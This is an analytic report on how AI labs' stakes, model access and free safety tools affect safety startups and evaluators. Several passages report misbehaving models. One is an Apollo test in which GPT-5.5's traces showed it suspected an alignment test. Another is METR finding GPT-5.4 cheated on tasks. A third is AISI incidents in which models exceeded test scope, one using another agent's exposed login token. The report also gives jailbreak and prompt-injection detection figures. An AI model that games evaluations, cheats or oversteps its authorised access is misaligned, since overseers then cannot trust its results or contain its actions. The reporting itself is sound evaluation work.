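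OpenAI presents all four organisations as independently evaluating its models, but it would be more accurate to call three of them assessors and Goodfire a specialist supplier. There is nothing wrong with contract work, and Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability. Goodfire's tools may prevent more harm by improving a model than another critical report would. But if Goodfire later had to judge a model it had helped debug, it would have the same conflict of interest as Irregular.

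OpenAI evidently did not regard Anthropic's stake in Goodfire as a serious security risk. Goodfire's researchers may learn how OpenAI trains its models, but Anthropic owns only a fraction of 1% of the company, has no known board seat, and has no obvious way to find out what they learn. OpenAI would also have had trouble finding another company with the same expertise. Google was in a very different position when Meta bought into Scale AI.

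### Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI

Scale AI, founded in 2016, used many contractors to label text and images for training AI models, and later recruited nurses, people with doctorates and other specialists for harder tasks. Its customers included Google, OpenAI and Meta. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired its founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit working on superintelligence. The deal valued Scale at about $29 billion, roughly double its previous valuation.

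The shares carried no votes, and only a few of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were due to move to Meta, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Formally, Meta had bought a share of the profits without control. But Wang kept his seat on Scale's board while working for Meta, as Nguyen (2025) reports in *How Meta’s $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up*. He had also run the company for years and presumably knew a good deal about what each lab had ordered. A contract could stop Scale from passing new information to Meta, but Wang would still have what he learned before the deal.

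Google reacted first. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it intended to cut ties with Scale, in a report carried by Ada Derana as *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, when Scale's total revenue was $870 million, according to Verdict. That was about 17% of Scale's sales, and Google had planned to spend around $200 million in 2025. Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were also considering leaving, according to Verdict.

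OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence of the deal's effect. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said just after the announcement that OpenAI meant to keep working with Scale, because "we don't want to ice the ecosystem". Within days OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing the work out. But according to a spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025), it had started to do so before Meta invested. Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and OpenAI wanted more specialised expertise than Scale could offer. Forbes had reported the wind-down earlier, which supports this account. *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*, from TechRepublic, reports that OpenAI also denied being worried about Meta getting access to its trade secrets.

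In July, a month after the deal, Scale laid off 200 employees, or 14% of its staff, and cut back its use of contractors. It merged the 16 teams that prepared data for chatbots into five. Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, told staff that the company had hired too many people too quickly, but also mentioned "shifts in market demand", according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI to cut 14% of staff following Meta investment*. Both explanations are plausible, because overhiring hurts a company more when its largest customer leaves.

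### Why a rival's stake drives customers away

Orders for training data can reveal what a lab is planning. If a lab asks for 50,000 expert solutions to problems in tax law, anyone who sees the order can guess, perhaps months before the launch, that its next model will be better at accounting. Storyboard18's *Google to sever ties with Scale AI following Meta's significant stake* says Scale's other customers worried about exposing their research priorities and plans to a competitor. A customer that cannot check what the supplier tells its investor may leave as a precaution, so the supplier can lose business even if nothing leaks.

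A customer may also fear that the supplier will favour its owner. If Scale had only 30 suitable tax lawyers and both Meta and Google wanted them, Google might get the less experienced ones or wait longer for its data. Google would find favouritism hard to prove, since any supplier's work varies in quality.

Giving money to a rival is a smaller worry than revealing plans to it. If Scale made a profit of 10% on Google's planned $200 million, Meta's 49% share would be $9.8 million. Google could tolerate that if it valued the service, but letting Meta see Google's plans early could seriously damage them.

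Scale's customers could also leave easily. OpenAI was already buying from newer companies such as Mercor. ARPU reports that the head of Labelbox, another competitor, expected "hundreds of millions of new revenue" from customers leaving Scale, and that the top labs' demand for Handshake's services tripled overnight. Some labs planned to hire their own experts and do the work in-house. A supplier with no close substitute could probably keep more of its customers after a similar deal, at least until they found a replacement.

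An evaluator sees more sensitive material than a labelling firm does, including unreleased models and the weaknesses in their safeguards. If Meta owned 49% of Apollo, Google would have to worry that Meta would learn from Apollo's tests how to attack Google's models, and that Apollo would describe Google's faults more harshly than Meta's. Readers of Apollo's reports would also worry about this bias. Apollo's policy of refusing investments from the labs it evaluates therefore protects its sales as well as its independence.

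### Scale after the deal

Scale survived, partly by changing what it sold. By September 2025 it was moving beyond labelling into AI applications and services, with a focus on government, as Droege explained in Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). A defence ministry has less reason than Google to care that Meta owns half of its supplier. The Pentagon awarded Scale a $100 million contract that September and raised it to $500 million in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026).

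The labelling business also recovered, by Scale's own account. *Scale's Next Era* says that the business grew strongly in 2025, did best in the second half of the year and became profitable. Heath (2026), in *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal*, reports that the company as a whole had its highest revenue ever and reached an annual rate of $1 billion. An annual rate projects a recent period's sales over a full year, so it can exceed the year's actual revenue.

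These results suggest the deal didn't ruin Scale, but they don't show who replaced the lost customers. If Google's $150 million disappeared entirely, other clients must have added about $280 million for the total to rise from $870 million to $1 billion. Meta may have supplied much of that, since it had said it would deepen its work with Scale. If so, Scale has replaced several competing customers with one that also owns half the company, and is more dependent than before.

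Scale's earlier shareholders did well from the deal, sharing in the proceeds at twice the old valuation. Staff also received some of the money, but some lost their jobs a month later. Anyone who invests in Scale now will find it harder to sell their shares. Greg Martin of Rainmaker Securities, which trades shares in private companies, said in Newsio's *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025) that Scale no longer seemed able to go public, and that investors wondered whether it had already had its exit, the sale or stock market listing that pays them back. A rival lab would be unlikely to buy the 51% that Meta does not own.

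### What rights a stake can carry

A lab's influence over a startup depends on the rights in its investment contract as well as how many shares it holds. Information rights entitle an investor to regular accounts and budgets. If Anthropic had them at Goodfire, it might be able to see how much OpenAI was paying and when its contract would end. Startups usually reserve these rights for their larger investors and often refuse them to competitors.

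A board seat gives an investor more, because directors see the company's plans, appoint its chief executive and vote on any sale. An investor may instead appoint an observer, who attends the meetings without a vote. An observer from a lab would still hear much the same information as a director, and customers that compete with the lab worry most about it getting that information. Companies can reduce the risk by asking the lab's representative to leave the room when the board discusses the lab's competitors.

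A right of first refusal on a sale lets an investor match another buyer's offer before the company can accept it, which can discourage others from bidding. If Anthropic had held this right over Goodfire, OpenAI could have spent months examining the company and negotiating a price, only for Anthropic to buy it on the same terms. Worse, OpenAI would have succeeded only if Anthropic, which might know Goodfire better, thought the price was too high. Fewer bids mean a lower price for the founders, so the right can cost them far more than the original investment brought in.

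A lab's investment also sends a signal to other investors, which can later hurt the startup. If the lab invests early and then declines to join the next round, they may wonder what it has learned. Goodfire seems to have avoided this problem, since it reached a $1.25 billion valuation apparently without more money from Anthropic. It probably helped that Anthropic's first investment was too small for other investors to expect a second.

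| | Anthropic and Goodfire | Meta and Scale AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Reportedly $1 million | $14.3 billion |
| Share of the company | Undisclosed, probably under 1% | 49%, without votes |
| Link to the board | None announced; a partner at Menlo has a seat | Scale's founder stayed on the board after joining Meta |
| Response of a rival lab | OpenAI tried to buy Goodfire, then brought it in | Google planned to move its work elsewhere |

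Meta invested more than 14,000 times as much in Scale as Anthropic did in Goodfire. A larger stake gives a lab more reason to interfere and usually more ways to do it, and customers know this. But a lab's influence also depends on its shareholder rights. A lab with 5% and a right of first refusal may have more say over a sale than one with 15% and ordinary shares. Goodfire and Scale also differ in how easily their customers could replace them, so we can't tell from these two cases how large a stake has to be before rival labs leave. A safety startup that takes money from a lab could reassure its other customers by publishing the lab's name and the rights that come with its shares.

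### Other lab money in safety and security

OpenAI has also invested in security startups. According to press reports in 2025, the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund OpenAI set up, invested in Adaptive Security and Valthos. Adaptive Security trains employees to recognise scams that use AI-generated voices and video, and Valthos develops software to defend against biological threats. OpenAI itself reportedly led the first funding round of Red Queen Bio, another biological defence company.

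These companies mainly protect people against the misuse of AI, so they have less of a conflict of interest than an evaluator would. An employer that buys Adaptive Security's training against fake phone calls does not rely on the company to judge whether OpenAI's models are safe. The connection could still matter if one of these companies discovered that criminals preferred OpenAI's models to rival models, because it would have to decide whether to publish a finding that embarrassed its shareholder.

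A lab's investment can give founders early access to its models, advice from its researchers and a name that impresses customers. The lab gets a share of any profits and can closely watch a market it might enter. It may also gain politically, since a lab criticised for making cyberattacks or biological weapons easier can point to the defences it is paying for. That doesn't make the defences less useful, and these startups might have struggled to raise as much elsewhere.

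A lab that wants its own security product may prefer to buy a whole company. According to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*, OpenAI wants to build a substantial cybersecurity business and has begun discussing buying Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes security flaws in open-source code. If OpenAI buys the company, other labs that hire Trail of Bits will face the same choice Google faced with Scale.

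## Windsurf: losing access to a lab's models

In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's access to its Claude models in response to reports that OpenAI was buying the startup, whose coding tool ran partly on Claude. Google similarly planned to stop buying from Scale AI after Meta bought a stake in it that month. Windsurf is not a safety firm, but many safety startups also rent models from the labs, and some need access to those models to test them.

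### From the takeover reports to the return of Claude

News of OpenAI's interest in Windsurf emerged in April 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In May, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was in exclusive talks to buy the company for up to $3 billion. Later that month, Anthropic launched Claude 4 without giving Windsurf direct access, though competing tools such as Cursor and Cognition's Devin had it, according to The American Bazaar.

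At the start of June, Windsurf announced that Anthropic was withdrawing nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for three older models, versions of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to the announcement, which its later owner Cognition now hosts as *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Windsurf bought Claude capacity from other companies that host the model, but could not find enough in time. It stopped offering Claude to free and trial users unless they supplied a key to their own Anthropic account. It also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage people to switch.

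OpenAI never completed the purchase. Its period of exclusive talks expired, and on 11 July Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and several researchers. Google paid $2.4 billion for the staff and a licence to some of the technology, but took no stake in the company, according to VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition, makers of Devin*. Three days later Cognition agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf, which it said would have full access to the latest Claude models. By 16 July paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4.

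Windsurf seems to have avoided serious damage during the six weeks. One of its executives said that usage had not dropped significantly, though the return of Claude was users' "#1 request and frustration", according to TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025). The executive had an incentive to reassure Windsurf's new owner, but the claim is plausible because Windsurf had annualised sales of $82 million and a good substitute in Gemini. A smaller startup that relied on Claude alone could have lost most of its customers.

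### Anthropic's explanation

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the main reason for the cut was OpenAI's reported takeover of Windsurf. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting partnerships. Windsurf had said when it announced the cut that it was willing to pay for the capacity and wanted to keep recommending Claude to its users.

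The shortage may well have been real, but it explains only why Anthropic had to turn some customers away, not why it chose Windsurf. Protecting Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, doesn't fully explain the choice either, because Cursor also competed with Claude Code and Kaplan named it as the kind of partner Anthropic wanted. Anthropic restored Windsurf's access within days of the sale to Cognition, which also suggests that the prospective owner mattered most.

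Anthropic had an understandable commercial reason not to supply its largest competitor. But as Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out, Windsurf was still independent as far as the public knew. It lost its supply of Anthropic's models because of an unconfirmed purchase that never took place. A safety startup in talks with one lab could therefore lose another lab's models before it has a deal, which would weaken its position if the talks failed.

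### Anthropic's cut-off of OpenAI

On 1 August 2025 news broke that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's own access to Claude. Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy* that Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms of service by using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal tools and compared Claude's answers with those of its own models. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that the comparisons covered coding, creative writing and safety subjects such as self-harm.

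OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard in the industry and noted that Anthropic could still use its API. Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*.

This exception is encouraging because Anthropic accepted that even a direct competitor should be able to test its models for safety. But it is hard to decide which tests qualify. Comparing how Claude and GPT-5 respond to someone in distress is a safety evaluation, but OpenAI can also use the results to improve its product. Similarly, if a guardrail startup shows that a lab's built-in filter misses 5% of attacks, the finding is useful for safety but also helps the startup sell its own filter.

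### The model as test subject, engine and judge

The effect of losing access to a model depends on how a safety startup uses it. An evaluator hired to test Claude cannot test Gemini instead. It may be able to rent a released version of Claude from a cloud company, as Windsurf did, but it would lose any special access Anthropic had given it.

Such access can change what an evaluator concludes. OpenAI says in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that it has given METR and Apollo reasoning traces, records of a model's intermediate thinking, since GPT-5. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it understood that a high score might lead its developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model answered almost everything correctly, but the traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of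 these samples, compared with none in the control samples. Without the traces, Apollo would have seen only the good behaviour and might have trusted it too much.

Losing some access can also distort results. OpenAI's playbook describes a cyber evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the larger budget. A lab that lowers an evaluator's usage limit can therefore make its model look less dangerous, even if it only wants to save capacity.

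Other startups use a lab's model as the engine of a product, such as a monitor that asks Claude whether each action by a coding agent looks harmful. If Claude becomes unavailable, the startup must either stop its customers' agents or let them work unchecked until it has connected another model. Connecting one may take a day, but matching the old performance takes longer. Suppose a monitor checks a million actions a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The old model catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, while its replacement catches 92% and wrongly flags 1%:

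Missed harmful actions: 50 before, 80 after

False alarms: 0.005 × 999,000 ≈ 5,000 before, 0.01 × 999,000 ≈ 10,000 after

Both models sound accurate, but the customer's staff would have twice as many false alarms to investigate, and more harmful actions would get through.

A startup may also use a model as a judge, to grade thousands of answers that people have no time to read. Replacing the judge is technically easy, but the new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Suppose the old judge marked 8% of a chatbot's answers as harmful, and a new judge marks 9% of the next version's answers. The chatbot appears to have become worse, but if the new judge would have marked 11% of the earlier answers, the chatbot has improved. The startup can find this out only by keeping the old answers and paying to have the new judge grade them.

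METR did similar work when it expanded its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, re-evaluating models to keep their scores comparable. Grading standards can greatly affect results. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours, but human reviewers found that it had cheated in some of its successes. Discounting those lowered the estimate to about six hours.

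### What the contracts allow

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow it to end a contract for any reason on 30 days' notice. The terms of Windsurf's contract are not public. Even a 30-day notice requirement might not have protected Windsurf, because the standard terms guarantee no minimum capacity and Anthropic could reduce a customer's capacity without ending the contract.

Anthropic can suspend a customer much faster. It may do so if it reasonably believes that the customer has broken its rules, that someone is attacking its services, or that supplying the customer would become materially more expensive. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice, but accepts no liability for losses from the suspension. Anthropic can suspend "any portion or all" of the service, so if a startup red-teams Claude and also runs its monitor on Claude, a suspension over the red-teaming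 could shut down the monitor too.

The terms also forbid customers to use Claude to build "a competing product or service", which could cover many safety tools now that labs sell or give away their own. OpenAI's restriction is narrower. Its 2025 services agreement bars customers from using a model's output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI, unless an exception applies. An older contract, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, made an exception for classifiers that the customer did not distribute or sell. This exception allowed a bank to train a filter for its own chatbot, but it did not cover a startup training the same filter for sale. The startup would have to argue that its filter did not compete with OpenAI's products, which is difficult now that OpenAI offers an open-weight safety classifier.

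Under the *Business Terms*, OpenAI had no general right to end a contract without cause before renewal. It could suspend customers to prevent a security risk or for repeated or material violations of its policies. It promised to make reasonable efforts to warn them and let them fix the problem first, which is better protection than Anthropic's terms offer. But OpenAI could raise prices with 14 days' notice, while Anthropic gives 30.

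Google's 2025 terms for its Gemini API likewise barred customers from using it to develop competing models. Its prohibited-use policy banned attempts to get round safety filters, though Google reserved the right to make exceptions for scientific work. Anthropic's usage policy that year required its permission for jailbreaking (using specially worded prompts to get past a model's safeguards). A startup that red-teamed Claude without permission would therefore have broken the policy, even if it reported every weakness responsibly.

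Ordinary customers can publish test results more easily than invited evaluators can. OpenAI and Anthropic both give customers ownership of the output, and Anthropic's main terms do not forbid publishing test results. But Anthropic can end a contract for any reason, including when a customer has just published an embarrassing result. Neither Windsurf nor OpenAI lost access to Claude over a critical finding, so these cases do not show whether a lab would cut off a customer for publishing one.

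### When testing looks like an attack

Labs look for abuse mainly with software that scans requests for dangerous content and suspicious patterns. A red team might send 5,000 versions of a request for malicious code in an afternoon to see which ones the model answers, and a criminal looking for a version that works would do much the same. The software has no information about the tester's contract or intentions, so it can easily flag both accounts.

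Ars Technica reported in September 2024 that OpenAI had sent warnings to people who tried to make its o1 model reveal its reasoning. Marco Figueroa, who managed a programme at Mozilla that pays people for finding flaws in AI systems, said he received one after his red teaming. OpenAI now gives reasoning traces from its newer models by agreement to METR and Apollo, evaluators it has chosen, while other researchers risk a ban if they try to extract such traces themselves.

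Midjourney, an image-generation company, went further and banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that its model could produce near-copies of film scenes, according to an article he wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024. His work concerned copyright, but a safety tester who published similar evidence would run the same risk. Southen and Figueroa are individuals who chose to speak out. A startup has more reason to keep a suspension quiet, since the news would worry its customers, so there may be many more cases than are publicly known.

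### Access after the incidents of 2026

Governments can also cut off a startup's access to models. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic said it had withdrawn access to two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government, citing national security, had ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). By November, Anthropic had released a newer version, Fable 5.2.

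Security companies were especially exposed to the order because they often employ engineers from many countries. One person quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warned that a blunt restriction could hurt defenders and delay fixes to vulnerable software. No contract with Anthropic could have protected these companies, since Anthropic had to obey the order.

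In late July, outside evaluations gave labs a strong reason to be more careful about access. Britain's AI Security Institute had let models attack simulated networks and given them internet access to download tools. It had also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, to measure what the model could do. The institute found 19 cases in which models from OpenAI and another lab went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of these, Sol used a login token that the other lab's agent had left exposed online.

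The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. It had told the models which systems to attack but had not explained what they could do on the open internet, and it considers this a possible cause. A day later Irregular told OpenAI about one of the incidents in its own test environment. An exercise's invented target happened to share its name with a real website, so the model attacked the real one.

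On 4 August OpenAI (2026) described both incidents and promised to review its approach to outside testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards and what it expects of testers on isolation, monitoring and stopping a test. It announced no new conditions that day. If stricter conditions follow, a well-funded firm such as Irregular can probably afford them, but a five-person startup may struggle to build a secure facility and staff it around the clock. Stricter conditions could therefore make testing safer but leave labs with fewer evaluators to choose from.

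OpenAI's September principles pointed towards more access for approved testers. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants outsiders to test its safeguards with "grey box" access, which usually means that testers know something about how a system works but cannot see all of it. OpenAI had already introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme for security work more generally in February 2026. The programme lets people and companies that verify their identity use OpenAI's models for defensive tasks that its filters might otherwise block.

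Such tiers are a sensible response to the similarity between attackers' and testers' requests, and they are more open than the private invitations that evaluators of unreleased models depend on. But the lab still decides who qualifies and can change its mind. A startup that builds its business on a higher tier has more to lose if the lab returns it to ordinary access.

### Possible remedies

Windsurf's experience is a good argument for having several suppliers. A startup that has already tested its monitor on both Gemini and Claude can switch in hours instead of weeks. But it has to repeat the testing whenever either model changes, and a second supplier doesn't help an evaluator that needs one particular model. A startup could also lose several suppliers at once. If OpenAI agreed to buy it, Anthropic and Google might both stop supplying it, and a government order could cover several labs.

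Open-weight models offer stronger protection, because no lab can take back a copy that a startup has downloaded. They suit judges particularly well, since the startup can keep the same version for years and compare its results over time. But the startup needs its own hardware or a hosting company, and the best open models are some months behind the labs' strongest. A monitor built on a weaker model may miss a stronger agent's tricks. Evaluators of the labs' products also gain little from open models, because testing an open model doesn't show how a closed one behaves.

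Startups can try to negotiate longer notice. With 60 days' notice, Windsurf would probably have found more Claude capacity elsewhere, and the OpenAI talks would have collapsed before the cut took effect. Labs need to be able to stop an attack immediately, so a contract could allow instant suspension for security reasons but require 60 days' notice, with capacity unchanged during that time, for commercial ones. Few startups spend enough to obtain such terms, and a lab short of computing power would charge for guaranteeing capacity.

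A notice requirement also needs a penalty for breaking it. Anthropic's standard terms limit damages to the last 12 months' fees and exclude lost profits. A startup that pays $600,000 a year for Claude and loses $2 million in profit could recover none of it, even if Anthropic had broken the contract. Labs have reason to insist on these limits because a customer's losses can far exceed its fees.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and others, 2024) proposes a different kind of protection. Labs would promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. They would also protect those researchers' accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities or other trusted bodies vouch for the researchers or by offering an independent appeal. This would have helped someone in Southen's position more than any change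 to notice periods.

The obvious objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Vetting researchers in advance reduces this risk, but it slows the work and may exclude newcomers without a well-known employer. It is also unclear whether a startup would count as acting in good faith if it sells its findings or a filter that competes with the lab's own. Limiting the promise to academics would leave out much of the industry, but extending it to every company would give competitors an excuse to study a lab's models.

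A safe harbor would not have helped Windsurf either, because Anthropic did not accuse it of misusing Claude. A lab could promise never to punish good-faith testing and still decline to renew a contract or share its next model. The promise would also not bind third parties, so if a model broke into a real website during a startup's test, as happened to Irregular, the website's owner could still sue the startup.

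## Llama Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and other free tools from the labs

Safety startups can lose customers to the labs even if they keep access to the labs' models, because the labs give away similar tools. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic have all released free software for filtering or testing AI systems. Several of these tools are safety classifiers, which are the core of many guardrails that startups sell.

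### From a message to a verdict

A safety classifier splits a message into tokens and calculates how likely the text is to belong to a forbidden category such as hate speech, usually in less than a second. The deployer chooses a threshold, perhaps 0.7, and a program around the classifier blocks or flags every message that scores higher. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety also grades how severe the content is, according to *ExpGuard* (2026).

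A lower threshold for blocking messages stops more harmful ones but also more harmless ones. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) measured this trade-off in Qwen3Guard, a free classifier from the Chinese company Alibaba that labels text safe, controversial or unsafe. Counting "controversial" as unsafe raised the share of unsafe messages Qwen3Guard caught from 47% to 84%, but lowered the share of its warnings that were correct from 89% to 69%.

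Llama Guard is a language model that Meta trained to sort text into fixed categories, 14 of them in the fourth version. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the text is unsafe, a code for the category. A deployer can leave out categories it doesn't need, but a bank that wants to stop its chatbot from discussing competitors' mortgages would probably have to retrain the model on its own examples. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) says that such classifiers can miss subtle harms, implicit bias and messages in other languages, because their categories and training examples are limited.

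OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a message and a policy written by the deployer, works through how the policy applies, and gives a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that an ordinary classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of labeled examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the bank could add a sentence about mortgages to its policy and apply the new rule the same afternoon.

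This flexibility requires more time and computing power. OpenAI uses a similar tool internally, and in some launches safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing power. To reduce this load, OpenAI often runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the relevant messages to the slower model. It also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. In a test that required the right answer under several policies at once, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

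### What the labs have released

Most of the main free tools are downloads, which users can keep, but two are services that run on OpenAI's own servers.

| Tool | Released | Terms | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2022; new model in September 2024 | Free service; the model stays on OpenAI's servers | Labels text and images by fixed categories |
| Meta's Llama Guard | December 2023; version 4 in April 2025 | Download under Meta's own Llama licences | Labels prompts and answers by fixed categories |
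| Google's ShieldGemma | July 2024 | Download under Google's Gemma terms | Checks text for sexual content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment |
| Meta's LlamaFirewall | April 2025 | Open-source code; some models under a Llama licence | Screens AI agents for hidden instructions and insecure code |
| OpenAI's Guardrails library | October 2025 | Open source (MIT licence) | Adds checks to the inputs and outputs of an application |
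| Anthropic's Petri | October 2025; version 3 in May 2026 | Open source | Explores how a model behaves in simulated conversations |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard | 29 October 2025 | Download under the Apache 2.0 licence | Applies the deployer's written policy to text |
| Anthropic's Bloom | 19 December 2025 | Open source | Measures how often and how severely a model shows one chosen behaviour |
| OpenAI's child-abuse image classifier | 16 November 2026 | Free service for vetted organisations | Detects abuse images, including AI-generated ones |

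The Apache 2.0 licence for gpt-oss-safeguard lets startups modify the model and sell the result. Meta's licences are more restrictive, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission.

Petri and Bloom compete with evaluators more than with guardrail vendors. In Petri, an AI agent talks to the model under test, playing the user and simulating the tools. Anthropic tried it on 14 frontier models with 111 starting instructions and drew out behaviour such as deception and attempts to undermine oversight. Bloom is narrower and measures a behaviour that the researcher specifies. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports results for four behaviours in 16 models.

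### Free and paid guardrails in independent tests

In recent tests, the best free guardrails matched or beat the paid ones, though some of the best-known free ones did badly. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers. None of the three researchers sells guardrails, and Britain's AI Security Institute gave the project a grant. The main test of incoming messages used 1,100 harmful prompts in 11 categories and 300 harmless ones. The table shows eight of the results.

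| System | Price | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | Free | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s |
| Lakera Guard | Paid, with a free tier | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 s |
| GPT-5.2, a general model | Paid | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Free | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 s |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Free | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 s |
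| Llama Guard 4 | Free | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 s |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Paid | 52.9% | 1.7% | Not timed |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Free | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 s |

Azure's figures come from a single run, while the others are averages of five. Lakera Guard ran on its default settings, which a paying customer would probably adjust. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline prompts, so all the systems would probably raise more false alarms in real use.

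Attacks are harder to detect. When the three researchers disguised requests with jailbreaks, Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful ones but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% and flagged 15.9%. Part of this gap comes from disagreement about what a guardrail should flag. The researchers counted a recipe request hidden in code as harmless, but a security team might want to know about any request hidden in code.

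Lakera Guard did better on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page. It caught 95.6% of these attacks, compared with 69% for the best general model, but it also flagged 14.4% of the harmless text. PIGuard, a free detector from academic researchers, caught 92.1% and flagged only 0.3%. Meta's free Prompt Guard 2 caught about 58%. Of 19 systems, free and paid, 17 caught fewer than half of the requests drawn as pictures made of keyboard characters.

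Guardrail vendors also compete with the general model that a customer already rents. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), an earlier study from the same project, found that general models with a very simple prompt outperformed specialised commercial products, and concluded that none of the five products on the market was good enough for high-stakes use. By 2026 specialised classifiers had caught up with general models on ordinary moderation and were typically five times as fast. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), a test of guardrails that handle other media as well as text, two of the top three systems were still general models not specially trained for the job.

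Harsh and colleagues got much worse results for the labs' tools. They ran 14 free classifiers on 79,331 samples, and Llama Guard 4 missed 67% of the unsafe ones. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model missed 75%. About 85% of the samples came from a collection of toxic text labelled by an automatic scoring tool, and many of them were merely profane. Llama Guard has no category for profanity, which helps explain why it caught only 12% of the profane text but 81% of the violent content. Profanity does not explain why gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 37% of the violent content, but its results depend partly on the policy that testers give it.

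The way researchers set up a test can affect the results as much as the choice of model. Hate speech is one of the four categories Google built ShieldGemma to detect, yet the model caught 3% of it in Waibl and colleagues' test and 65% in Harsh and colleagues'. A deployer should therefore test a few candidates on its own messages before choosing one. This takes some expertise, which a vendor can charge for.

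### The cost of checking 100 million messages

Suppose a deployer checks 100 million short messages a month. At the list price that Waibl and colleagues recorded, Azure AI Content Safety costs about $0.76 per 1,000 messages of up to 1,000 characters each. The deployer also needs someone to connect the service and handle complaints. If an engineer costs $20,000 a month, which is an assumption, and this takes half of one engineer's time, the total is:

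100,000 × $0.76 + $10,000 = $86,000

The alternative is to run the 8B version of Qwen3Guard on rented H100 chips at $2.39 an hour. If each chip takes one message at a time, this costs $0.129 per 1,000 messages. But messages arrive unevenly, so the deployer rents twice the average capacity. It also needs two engineers, again an assumption, to keep the system running and update it:

2 × 100,000 × $0.129 + $40,000 = $65,800

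The free model, Qwen3Guard, saves the deployer about $20,000 a month compared with Azure, but it is cheaper only above about 60 million messages a month. Each million messages costs $258 with Qwen3Guard and $760 with Azure, and the $502 difference has to offset the $30,000 a month in staff costs that self-hosting adds.

This result depends heavily on staffing. A deployer that needed four engineers would have to check about 140 million messages to break even, but one whose existing team had spare time might save money at a far lower volume. At 100 million messages, a 27% discount, to $0.56, would make the paid service cost the same as the free model, and large customers often get discounts of that size.

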